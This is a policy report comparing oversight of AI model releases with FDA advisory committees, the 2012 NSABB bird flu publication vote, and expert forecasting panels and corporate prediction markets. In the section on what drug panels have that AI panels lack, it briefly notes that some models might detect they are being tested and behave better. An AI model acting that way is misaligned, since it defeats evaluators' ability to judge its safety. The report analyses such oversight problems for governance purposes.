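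Like delay, the secrecy of the review hurts competition. Stan (2026) says in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that large companies saw the new rules, while open-source developers were mostly left out. Small developers can't prepare for a test they have never seen. The government could fix this by ending the secrecy while keeping the review.

### The framework in December 2026

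The White House said it had finished the framework by the August 1 deadline. It would not disclose the contents, who had read them or when companies would start using them, as Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to the UK's AI Security Institute, whose tests of American models have found problems that the developers' own tests missed. In early November, the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

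The classified tests may need to stay secret, because publishing them could help developers train models to pass them. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, the time limits or the number of models the government has reviewed.

The European Union has written its powers into law, but it does not approve models before release either. Under its AI Act, developers must notify the European Commission about models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but the Commission's AI Office can't refuse them entry to the market. The Commission's stronger powers apply after release. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate a model if the documentation is inadequate or its scientific panel raises an alert, and to demand access to the model or its source code, according to The Next Web. The Act also lets it ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine a developer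 that refuses. Europe could therefore have acted against Fable 5 after its launch, as Washington did, but the Commission would have had to tell Anthropic the exact grounds for its decision.

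## Expert committees that vote: the FDA's drug advisory panels

Nobody may sell a new prescription drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Congress has given no agency a similar power over AI models. For some of its hardest decisions, the FDA asks a committee of outside experts to vote in public, then makes the final decision itself. Researchers have studied hundreds of these votes and know how often the FDA followed them, but they know much less about how often the committees were right.

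### How a committee works

Most panel members are doctors, statisticians and other researchers. A consumer representative speaks for the general public, and a patient representative speaks for people with the disease the drug is meant to treat. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* reports that the typical meeting had 15 members and that the FDA had added about half of them temporarily.

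Chan and Markou describe the procedure in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*. Before the meeting, the company and the FDA each send the members a briefing document with the trial results, the proposed label and the plans for monitoring the drug after it goes on sale. At the meeting, the company presents its case, FDA staff present their own analysis, and members question both. The members then discuss the drug among themselves and vote on questions that the FDA has written. Since August 2007, they have voted simultaneously, usually by pressing buttons, and then explained their votes for the record.

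Typical questions are "Should this drug be approved?" and "Does the benefit outweigh the risk of this drug?", according to Harvard Gazette's *Just who gets a say at FDA public drug approval hearings* (2025). Both questions involve value judgments as well as facts.

Members of the public can speak too, but those who do are not a representative sample. HealthDay's *Most speakers at FDA advisory committee meetings support drug approval* describes an analysis of 1,481 testimonies at 155 meetings, in which 48% of the speakers were patients or their relatives. People whom a drug will later harm don't know it yet, so they rarely come to object.

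Some speakers also have ties to the company. One example is flibanserin, a Sprout Pharmaceuticals drug for low sexual desire in women. Yale Journal on Regulation's *FDA Advisory Committees and Industry-Funded Patient Advocacy* notes that many who spoke for the drug had received money from Sprout, for example for travel, or represented groups in a coalition that campaigned for it. Flibanserin had lost its first committee vote but won the second, and the FDA approved it. The speakers may not have changed any votes, but paying for supporters' travel is an inexpensive way for a company to try to influence a committee.

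### How often the FDA follows the vote

Two large studies seem to disagree about whether the FDA or its committees are more cautious: Zhang and colleagues' *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (2019) and Daval, Teng and colleagues' *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (2023).

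| | Zhang and colleagues | Daval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2008–2015 | 2010–2021 |
| Products | Drugs and medical devices | Prescription drugs |
| Votes compared with FDA decisions | 376 | 298 |
| Cut-off for the FDA's decision | One year after the vote | November 2022 |
| FDA agreed with the committee | 78% | 88% |
| Disagreements in which the FDA was stricter | 75% | 28% |

Most of the contradiction comes from the cut-off date. In Daval and colleagues' data on new drugs, one year after the votes, the FDA had not approved 22 of the 149 drugs that committees favoured and had approved 8 of the 66 they opposed. It was therefore stricter than the committees in 73% of these 30 disagreements, much as Zhang and colleagues found. It later approved most of the 22, and more of the drugs that committees had opposed. By November 2022, it had approved 97% of the drugs that committees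 favoured and 33% of those they opposed, leaving out votes that a later vote had replaced.

The FDA often approved drugs after a negative vote, but with a long delay. Among drugs it eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one. Companies can collect better evidence in that time, so a late approval may not mean the FDA overruled its advisers. But the FDA rarely asked its advisers to vote again on the new evidence. It did so for six of the drugs they had opposed, and they supported all six the second time.

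The FDA seems slower to act against products already on sale. In *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree* (Brennan 2019), Audrey Zhang says the agency departed from 13 of 27 committee votes on safety measures, such as new warnings or a withdrawal. In 12 of those cases, the committee wanted a measure that the agency had not taken a year later. Daval and colleagues found much more agreement (23 of 26 votes), but they allowed more time and left out devices. If regulators hesitate more after a launch, an AI panel would have the most influence before release, when fewer customers depend on the model.

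### Agreement is not accuracy

High agreement between the FDA and its committees doesn't show that the committees judge well, because agreement would be 100% if the FDA copied every vote, even random ones. Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the FDA, that they may predict what it was going to do anyway, or that the FDA may organise the committee to favour the decision it wants. The FDA could find out how much the votes matter by recording its provisional decision before each meeting. An AI company could do the same before it hears from outside evaluators.

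Chan and Markou come closer to measuring accuracy. They tracked 215 drugs that committees recommended and the FDA approved between 1999 and 2016. Eleven (5%) later left the market because of safety or effectiveness problems. Others received a new boxed warning, the most prominent warning on a drug's label, which suggests the committee had missed a serious risk.

These errors became rarer after 2007, when the panels switched from voting aloud, one member after another, to voting simultaneously. *Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) estimates that under the old system about half of the panellists were willing to vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that they actually did so in 9% of votes. Such herding undermines the independence that the jury theorem requires. After the switch, the share of approved drugs that later left the market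 fell from 8.6% to 3.4%. Among drugs approved without a boxed warning, the share that later received one fell from 33% to 9%.

Chan and Markou think better discussion explains much of the improvement. A member who can't wait to see how others vote has to find out beforehand what they think. After the change, members directed more of their questions to each other, shared speaking time more equally, and discussed a wider range of topics. Unanimous votes fell from about 45% to 26%.

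The evidence on withdrawals is weak, because 11 cases are too few to rule out chance. The fall in boxed warnings is more convincing, since it remains after adjusting for how long each drug had been on sale. But every committee switched at the same time, and Congress gave the FDA new powers over drug safety in the same year. After the change, the FDA put a boxed warning on 53% of the drugs at approval, up from 39%. Its own staff may therefore deserve some of the credit for spotting risks earlier.

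The study also doesn't measure how often committees wrongly oppose good drugs. When the FDA agrees with such a vote, patients never get the drug and nobody records a mistake. The drugs that the FDA approved despite a negative vote could reveal some of these mistaken votes, but Chan and Markou left them out. Researchers could check whether those drugs later caused more trouble than drugs that committees supported.

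Canen and Iaryczower (2024), in *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, estimate both kinds of error with a statistical model of how members learn from the presentations and then vote. The estimated chance of a correct recommendation was above 80% for seven of 15 committees and below 50% for four. The low figures were almost entirely due to members' preferences rather than poor information. Each of those four committees did very well with either good products or bad ones, and badly with the other kind. These estimates depend heavily on the model, which infers a product's quality from the meetings rather than from what later happened to patients. But they illustrate how a well-informed panel can still make many errors if its members care much more about avoiding one kind than the other.

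Dissent within the FDA may also be useful. *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions* (Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues, 2023) examined 174 new treatments approved from 2011 to 2015. The FDA later took safety action on 38% of the treatments its staff reviewers had disagreed about and 62% of the rest. The disputed treatments more often carried a boxed warning from the start, so the dissenters may have secured precautions that made later action unnecessary. An AI company that records only its safety staff's final recommendation would have no record of where they disagreed.

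### Whether money changes votes

*Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members between 1997 and 2011. Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. For members who sat on advisory boards only for that company, the figure was 4.97. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

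Odds ratios can make differences in probability sound larger than they are. If a member with no ties has a 60% chance of voting yes, an odds ratio of 1.49 raises that to 69%, and one of 4.97 raises it to 88%. Part of the difference may be due to companies hiring experts who already like their drugs.

One biased member seldom changes the result. Suppose 15 members vote independently, each with a 60% chance of voting yes. Raising one member's chance to 88% can change the result only if the other 14 split evenly, which happens about 16% of the time. The chance of a majority for approval rises by only about 4 percentage points (0.16 × 0.28). *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) describes a paper that similarly argued that conflicts had little practical effect on outcomes. Bias would have a larger effect if several members had ties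 to the same company, or if a biased member persuaded others during the discussion.

The FDA pays less attention to indirect ties. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) examined 234 voting meetings from 2013 to 2022. At 38% of them, a patient or consumer representative was active in an advocacy group that drug companies funded, and at 11% the group's donors included the maker of the drug under review. Often nobody disclosed these ties at the meeting. The study did not test whether they affected votes. An AI panel could have the same problem if it included people from charities or research groups that AI companies fund.

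### Aducanumab: a vote the FDA did not follow

The FDA's approval of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab (Aduhelm) is the best-known case of the agency rejecting its advisers' view. Biogen had stopped two large trials in 2019 because they seemed likely to fail. A later analysis found that patients on a high dose declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other. In November 2020, 10 of the 11 committee members voted against the drug, according to the Coalition for Healthcare Communication's *Only 6 Percent of Novel Drug Approvals in 2021 Involved Advisory Committee*.

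The FDA approved the drug seven months later, in June 2021, through a procedure called accelerated approval, which lets the agency rely on a biological marker that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The marker was a reduction in amyloid plaques, the protein deposits found in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The committee had not voted on whether that marker was good enough.

Three members resigned, according to Pink Sheet's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*. One of them, the Harvard professor Aaron Kesselheim, told The New York Times that the approval was possibly the FDA's worst in his memory.

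In 2022 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. Few people ever took it, and in January 2024 Biogen announced that it would stop sales. Biogen said it wanted to spend the money on other Alzheimer's treatments and that its decision had nothing to do with safety or effectiveness. The withdrawal therefore doesn't prove that the committee was right about the drug. Biogen also ended the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit, so the committee never got the evidence it had asked for.

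The committee could not stop the approval, but it made the weakness of the evidence public before any patient could buy the drug. Doctors and insurers could read the members' objections and decide for themselves whether to prescribe or cover it. An AI panel without a veto would have less indirect influence, because many of the people a model puts at risk never choose to use it.

The FDA also changed the grounds for approval after the vote, which exposes a weakness in the procedure. An AI company could similarly ask a panel about a general release, then use a different argument to justify giving the model to thousands of "trusted" customers. Requiring a new vote on new grounds would prevent this but cause some delay.

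Making the votes binding would be a much bigger change. It would have blocked aducanumab in 2021, but it would also have blocked the other drugs that the FDA approved after a negative vote, at least until another vote was held. Some of those drugs had better evidence by the time the FDA approved them. A veto would do less damage if the company could return quickly with new results.

### Speed, and the declining use of committees

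The FDA aims to review a standard application within ten months and a priority application within six. For drugs with a new active ingredient, this period starts after a 60-day initial check. The staff's review takes up most of the time, since a committee meeting usually lasts a day. The wait between a positive vote and approval alone has a median of 74 days, about the same as the time between the releases of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A review on the FDA's timetable would therefore be too slow for AI unless much of it took place while the company was still developing the model.

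In 2025 FDA commissioner Marty Makary launched a voucher programme intended to cut some reviews to one or two months. By November 2026 the agency appeared to have quietly paused it, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026).

The FDA had also been consulting its committees less. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* notes that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from 55% in 2010 to 6% in 2021. Pink Sheet reports that the FDA agreed with every recommendation in 2022. That record is less impressive than it sounds, because an agency that chooses when to ask for advice can avoid disagreement by not asking.

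The FDA also chooses the members and writes the questions, which gives it more influence over the result than a company could gain by hiring one adviser. There was little sign that it used temporary members to get the results it wanted between 2017 and 2021. The majority view among temporary members matched the FDA's later decision at 88% of meetings, compared with 81% for permanent members, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

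In 2025 the FDA's leaders began to bypass the regular committees more openly. Makary picked 12 experts to discuss hormone therapy for menopause. They recommended removing its boxed warnings, and in November health officials announced they would, as Zuckerman (2025) recounts in *The FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*. The consumer group Public Citizen objects in its publication Worst Pills, Best Pills that such panels limit the participation of FDA scientists and the public, and let the agency advance conclusions it has already reached. Zuckerman concedes that some members of the regular committees appear not to have read most of the briefing material, and that the FDA sometimes seems to have "stacked the deck" in choosing them.

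A formal expert panel can also support a product that has little evidence behind it. In July 2026 an FDA panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, a victory for the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Fidler (2026) reports in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* that substantive evidence of their benefits and safety was lacking. The week before, FDA staff had raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest, according to RAPS's newsletter *This Week at FDA*.

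The regular committees still meet. In 2026 one met to vote on treatments for Duchenne muscular dystrophy and melanoma, RAPS reports, and on September 30 the FDA (2026) began a national search for scientists and consumer representatives to fill vacancies. But the agency's leadership keeps changing. Kyle Diamantas was acting commissioner at the time of that announcement, and by December 1 Sara Brenner had taken over, also in an acting role (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*). The next commissioner could use the new members often or hardly at all, because the FDA usually decides for itself whether to hold a meeting.

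### What a drug panel has that an AI panel would lack

Drug committee members can study controlled trials, in which researchers give some patients the drug and others a placebo or an existing treatment. Suppose 3,000 patients take the drug and none has a particular side effect. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of seeing no cases would be only about 5% (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05), so the rate is probably lower. This estimate applies only to patients like those in the trial, and Chan and Markou note that the wider population often differs from them.

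Safety tests on an AI model don't support the same calculation. If a model refuses 3,000 dangerous requests, that is little evidence that it will refuse the next one, because attackers look for whatever the testers missed. Some models might also detect that they are being tested and behave better, which a drug can't do. And researchers can't run a controlled trial of whether releasing a model leads to an engineered epidemic.

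A drug also has a defined use. The committee considers one dose for one disease in one group of patients. Doctors may later prescribe the drug for something else, but they are trained to judge the risks. Programmers, students and criminals can all use a general-purpose model, so its benefits and harms depend on millions of uses that no panel can list. FDA committees are seldom unanimous even on their narrower questions.

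A company could make an AI panel's task more like the FDA's by asking it about one capability and one group of users. OpenAI did something similar when it initially gave only a small group of testers access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced cyber capability. A panel could review what those testers had done with it and vote on whether to extend access to hospital security teams. If the company later found misuse, it could cut off access, much as the FDA can withdraw a drug. It could not do this if it had released the model's weights. Dangerous research also can't be recalled once it is published, and a US biosecurity board voted on such a publication in 2012.

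## An expert vote on an irreversible release: the bird flu papers of 2012

In 2011 two research teams reported versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use to study how flu might spread between people. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts that advises the US government, first recommended publishing the work without its key details. In March 2012, after the teams had revised their papers, the board backed publishing both, one unanimously and the other by 12 votes to 6. Nobody can withdraw published information the way regulators can withdraw a drug, so the board's choice was closer to a decision about open weights than any drug approval is.

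### The first recommendation

H5N1 rarely infected people and did not spread easily between them, but about 60% of those known to have caught it had died. Scientists had not known whether it could become transmissible between mammals. The experiments suggested that it could, which gave governments a reason to prepare, but the details might also help someone produce such a virus. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands led the team that submitted its paper to Science, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin led the team that submitted to Nature. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

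The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints the official statements. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general conclusions but leaving out details that would let others repeat the experiments. Its members wrote in January 2012 that the recommendation was unanimous and the first of its kind in the life sciences. The government planned to share the missing details through a secure system with people who had a legitimate need for them.

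This advice was not binding, but both journals held the papers back. In January the authors and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in such experiments.

### What changed before the second vote

In February the World Health Organization (WHO) brought together 22 people, including researchers involved in the work and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They preferred full publication and agreed that leaving out details would not work for these papers. No system existed for sharing the details securely, and some participants thought knowledgeable scientists could work out the missing ones anyway.

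The board met again in closed session on March 29 and 30. It read the revised papers, questioned the authors, and received unpublished information about H5N1 in the wild and a classified security briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) confirms that the board voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. The majority wanted some scientific clarifications in Fouchier's paper before publication. The other six thought its data, methods and conclusions should stay unpublished.

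| Question | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Could Fouchier's paper soon help someone cause harm? | No, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because they seemed able to spread through the air and about as dangerous as the original virus |
| Would the findings help health officials? | Yes, new field data suggested they could improve surveillance and preparation | Not soon, because surveillance was too slow and wild viruses might evolve differently |
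| Would withholding them harm international cooperation? | Yes, other countries might think the United States was hiding useful health information | Cooperation was essential, but the benefits of publishing were unlikely to arrive fully in the near term |

The members disagreed mainly about facts, even though they had read the same paper. According to the WHO meeting's report, neither study was designed to measure how dangerous or how transmissible the altered viruses were, so the members voting on Fouchier's paper partly had to guess at both.

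By the second vote, the options had changed as well as the evidence. Michael Imperiale, a board member, told WRVO (2012) that officials had said legal and security obstacles made it impossible to share the details with only some people. That left full publication or none. Suppose a member thinks full publication would bring 10 units of benefit and 8 of harm, while a redacted paper with secure sharing would bring 8 of benefit and 3 of harm. This member prefers redaction, because its net benefit is 5, compared with 2 for full publication. If redaction is impossible, full publication is still better than publishing nothing, so the member switches sides without learning anything new about the virus. The second vote is therefore weak evidence that the first had exaggerated the danger.

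The board's rule in March also favoured publication. The board supported unrestricted communication unless the information could be directly misused to pose a "significant and near-term risk", or the risk was so large that no benefit could justify it. A near-term test is an odd choice for a permanent release, because a paper that is hard to misuse today will still be available when the missing steps become easier. At the meeting, Fouchier disclosed a further result that was not in the paper. A board that judges each new paper only on its own danger could approve a series of papers that it would have refused if they had been combined into one.

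### Did officials arrange the result?

Michael Osterholm, a flu expert at the University of Minnesota, voted for Kawaoka's paper and against Fouchier's. In a letter to the NIH official Amy Patterson, leaked two weeks after the meeting, he argued that the meeting's agenda and speakers were "designed to produce the outcome that occurred". *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012) describes his objections and comes from the research centre he directs.

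The experts who told the board how difficult the work would be to repeat did similar research themselves, so the board's recommendations would affect them. The board heard from nobody in frontline H5N1 surveillance, although better surveillance was a main argument for publishing. The security briefing did not cover rogue or irresponsible scientists who might repeat the experiments without proper precautions. Osterholm thought the officials were more interested in getting the government out of a dilemma than in weighing the risks carefully, though he did not suggest a sinister motive. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted against Fouchier's paper, said Osterholm had made "very valid points".

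*NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (CIDRAP News, 2012) summarises Patterson's letter rejecting the charge. She wrote that NIH had sent members a draft agenda eight days before the meeting, and that she could find no comments on it from Osterholm. She said he had not suggested any other experts to invite. An official from the US Department of Agriculture and a senior WHO official had represented surveillance, and Osterholm had presented some of the supposedly missing views himself. Many members had told her that the security briefing was thorough and helpful. She added that the board had not reconsidered its December advice, because it was judging revised papers.

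This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that officials fixed the result, since members could have objected in advance. It is less convincing on the quality of the evidence. Patterson argued that the board didn't need a disinterested specialist to explain how easily others could repeat the work, because its own members were impartial experts. But expertise in law or plant health doesn't qualify someone to judge that. Outsiders can't assess the security briefing because it was classified.

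A better agenda also may not have changed the result, since four of the 12 supporters would have had to switch sides for a majority to oppose Fouchier's paper. But whoever selects the evidence can influence every member at once. Suppose 18 members vote independently and each has a 50% chance of voting yes. The chance of a majority for yes is about 41%. If a one-sided presentation raises each member's chance to 65%, the chance of a majority rises to about 86%. In the earlier example of an FDA committee, one strongly biased member raised the chance of a majority by only about 4 percentage points. Disclosure rules that cover only the members therefore leave out the people who select the evidence, who can manipulate a panel more easily than a member can.

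The choice of members probably matters too. The WHO group, which included people directly involved in the research, favoured full publication about two months after the NSABB's advice against it became public. It had also seen new data, so its membership may explain only part of the difference.

NIH also had a conflict of interest, because it managed the board and had paid for the research. The board's 2024 charter, published on NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)* page, still requires a federal official assigned by NIH to approve every agenda. The charter estimates that the board needs 0.2 person-years of staff support annually, or about ten weeks of one person's time. A board with so little staff has to rely largely on evidence that others choose, as does OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which has no known staff of its own. An AI panel could reduce this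 problem by letting its most sceptical members choose some of the witnesses.

### What the board could not decide

In April the health secretary and the director of NIH accepted the board's advice and told the journals so. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in early May, and Science published Fouchier's in June. Because the board could only make recommendations, it could not have stopped either journal from publishing everything in December, and the delay of several months depended on the editors' cooperation.

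It had even less authority over Fouchier, who worked under Dutch law. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, acknowledged that the Dutch government was conducting its own review. After the board voted for publication, export controls still held up the paper, according to CIDRAP News' *Export controls still blocking publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study*. A government licensing rule could therefore delay publication in a way the expert vote could not. A US panel on AI would likewise have less authority over a foreign developer that wanted to publish its weights.

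The board also couldn't create the secure sharing system that its first recommendation required, although it again urged the government to build one. It became involved too late to decide whether anyone should do the experiments. In its March report, the board argued that researchers should identify such risks early, rather than when a paper is ready for publication.

### How the case resembles open weights

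A flu paper and a set of model weights both stay available once people have copied them. Both benefit researchers and institutions around the world, most of whom the decision-makers will never meet, and either could harm anyone. Good judges with nothing at stake are also hard to find. The scientists who best understood the H5N1 experiments did similar work, and many people who understand frontier models work for the companies that develop them or hope to build on open weights.

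It is still difficult to tell whether publication was right. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), an evidence review by the US Congress's audit office, found broad agreement that research that makes pathogens more dangerous is risky and has advanced scientific knowledge, but no agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments. That finding concerns the whole field, so it doesn't settle the value of these two papers. A lack of known attacks wouldn't settle the question either, because attacks would be rare whether or not publication was right.

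Open weights are riskier than a paper in one respect. Anyone with the hardware can run a downloaded model, while making a virus from a published paper still takes a laboratory and considerable skill. But withholding works better for weights. Scientists might guess the details missing from a paper, but they can't reconstruct a model's weights from a description. They would have to train a comparable model themselves.

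AI companies can also give selected users hosted access, which is the middle option that the board lost. A panel should therefore be suspicious if a company asks it to choose only between open weights and no release.

A panel could also treat a divided vote as a reason to wait, since it can later reverse a refusal but not a release. For example, a panel of 18 might require 15 votes for open weights and otherwise recommend hosted access while testers investigate the disagreement. Fouchier's paper would have fallen short of 15 votes. Waiting would have been risky in 2012, since a dangerous strain might have evolved naturally while health officials lacked the findings. Most users would lose much less by waiting for open weights, because they could use the hosted model in the meantime.

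### US policy since 2012

The government has since moved most of its control from publication to funding. It issued its first policy on reviewing such research in the same week as the board's second vote. In late 2014 it paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two kinds of coronavirus more dangerous or transmissible, and in 2017 it published guidance for reviewing similar proposals before funding them. It issued a broader policy in 2024. In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered stricter rules, and the next month NIH suspended funding for projects involving dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities.

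*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, issued on July 20, 2026, replaced the 2024 rules. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. This includes work that makes a pathogen more transmissible or able to infect new species, if it could have serious consequences for society. If it is unclear whether a project meets the definition, a single expert body must review it and advise the agency that wants to fund it, within 90 days if possible. The 2011 experiments would probably have needed at least this review.

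This body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report publicly each year on its recommendations. That addresses part of Osterholm's complaint. But the agencies that fund the research also set up the body, and barring everyone with a conflict could exclude some of the people who understand the work best. The policy gave the agencies until mid-October to establish the body, but they do not appear to have announced its members by early December. The 2025 suspension continues until the new review system is ready.

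Some microbiologists think the policy goes too far. ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, said the policy's broad categories could weaken the country's ability to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP News' *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The ban doesn't yet apply to research without federal money. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, but losing that funding would matter little to an AI company with private investors.

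Journals can still decide what to publish. The policy only suggests that editors consider a stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous gain-of-function work. It also doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. A group of federal agencies will monitor how AI is changing the field.

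Under the 2024 policy, the government also asked the NSABB for advice on AI models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, including when to release them and when to offer only controlled access. In September 2026 NIH's page listed no report on the subject and no meeting since November 2024. The board had five voting members out of a possible 25. Its charter was due to expire in April 2026, and the page showed no renewal.

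## Forecasts as advice: expert panels and prediction markets

The members of the NSABB voted for or against publishing the bird flu papers, so their votes did not show how likely each member thought a disaster was. Combining forecasts produces an estimate of that probability and leaves the decision to someone else. Researchers have used a panel of forecasters to estimate how much AI could raise the risk of an epidemic, and several large companies have run prediction markets on their own products. Both panels and markets can improve on a single expert's guess, but they work worst for rare disasters, which matter most in a release decision.

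### How much AI might raise the risk of an epidemic

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the annual risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Participants then estimated it again on the assumption that AI had gained certain abilities, and again with certain safeguards in place. The institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* calls this the largest study so far of expert views on how language models might help someone use a biological weapon.

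In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the baseline risk at 0.3% a year. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models had several specified abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems. It fell to about 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models better and suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic DNA. The experts therefore thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk, although some of those safeguards are outside any AI company's control.

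Most participants did not expect AI to beat human experts on the virology test until after 2030, but testing had shown that it already could, according to a TIME article reposted by Wish Pittsburgh. Their forecasts were at least five years too late, and they could in principle have checked whether AI had already passed.

This mistake affects the conditional estimates less than it affects the baseline. A company doesn't need a panel to predict when a model will pass a test, because it can run the test and then look up what the panel expected to follow. But the panel probably assumed in its 0.3% baseline that AI would still be fairly weak at virology in 2028, so the baseline was out of date when the study appeared. The error is also a reason to doubt the 1.5%, since people who don't know what current models can do may misjudge what someone could do with them.

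### From a forecast to a release decision

A conditional forecast can supply p, the probability of serious harm, for the comparison of p × H with B. The experts estimated that the specified AI abilities add 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk. If each epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, that would mean 1,200 extra expected deaths a year. With the safeguards, the added risk is 0.1 points, or 100 extra expected deaths a year.

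The size of the epidemic matters as much as its probability. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert estimates to convert test results into risks. In one scenario, an AI system enables an extra 10% of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering to make a virus as complex as influenza, and helps them plan an attack. The annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That increase is smaller than the institute's experts expected, but it amounts to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year because the calculation implies an average of about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. A panel that estimates only the chance of passing 100,000 deaths leaves out how far the toll might exceed that number, which is most of what the company needs to know.

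Neither study estimates the effect of releasing one particular model. A release may add much more risk if the model is the first of its kind than if a rival already sells one with the same abilities. The institute's two figures also apply to different imagined worlds. Someone who imagines AI matching top virologists by 2028 may also imagine cheaper laboratory equipment, so part of the 1.2 points may not be due to AI. A better pair of questions would differ only in whether the company releases the model under its planned safeguards or holds it back for a year.

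For example, a panel might estimate the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.50% with the release and 0.45% without it. At 1.4 million deaths per epidemic, that increase of 0.05 percentage points adds 700 expected deaths a year. If the company had published a limit of 0.02 points of added risk before consulting the panel, it would have to improve the safeguards and consult the panel again, or restrict access. The panel cannot choose that limit or decide who should be accountable for the result.

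The method of combining the forecasts can also decide the result. Suppose 24 of 46 experts put a risk at 0.3% and the other 22 put it at 10%. The median is 0.3% but the mean is about 4.9%, so the model would pass a 1% limit if the company used the median and fail if it used the mean. A company that picks the method after seeing the answers can get the result it wants. It should fix the method in advance and publish the full range of forecasts, since a split like this is a good reason to find out what the 22 are worried about.

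### Prediction markets inside companies

A panel estimates a risk once, while a market's estimate can change whenever someone learns something. If a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 when an event happens, a trader who thinks the event has a 40% chance expects to make 10 cents by buying it. Buying pushes the price up, and sales by more doubtful traders push it down.

Inside a company, a market could also help bad news reach managers. Employees may hesitate to tell an executive that a project is late, but a bet lets them express the same opinion without a confrontation. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2013) provides the best evidence on whether this works. It studies markets at Google, Ford and Koch Industries (called Firm X in the version published in 2015).

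Google let all employees bet on whether the company would meet its quarterly goals, such as launching a product on time. Ford invited staff in relevant departments to predict weekly sales of six vehicle lines and which new features focus groups would like. Koch chose 58 employees to forecast commodity prices, economic statistics and political events, and 57 took part. The rewards were small. Google spent $10,000 a quarter on a raffle in which successful traders got more tickets, Ford gave away a few $100 gift certificates, and Koch's best traders received only publicity.

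The markets did better than the companies' own experts in all four comparisons that Cowgill and Zitzewitz made. Ford's sales forecasts were the hardest test, because the company used them to plan production and had long employed specialists to make them. The market's mean squared error was 25% lower than the specialists', which means that its typical miss was about 13% smaller. The Ford sample was small, and a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. At Google and Koch, the experts' forecasts were less formal estimates made when setting up the markets, perhaps without much effort.

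Employees were too optimistic in some of these markets. At Google, the bias was strongest in bets on whether projects would finish on time, an outcome that depended most on the employees themselves. People working on a project, and their friends, made about 10% of the trades and were more likely than others to bet on success. New employees were also more optimistic. On days when Google's share price rose by 2%, contracts on good outcomes were priced 3 to 4 percentage points higher than usual, though the effect soon disappeared.

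Other knowledgeable employees bet against the optimists and made money. Traders with good records kept trading while less successful ones tended to stop, and by the end of the study the bias at Google had essentially disappeared. An AI company that runs a market on a model's safety should therefore expect the team that built the model to be too confident, and should invite skilled staff from other teams to trade. If secrecy limits the market to the team that built the model, no other staff can correct its overconfidence.

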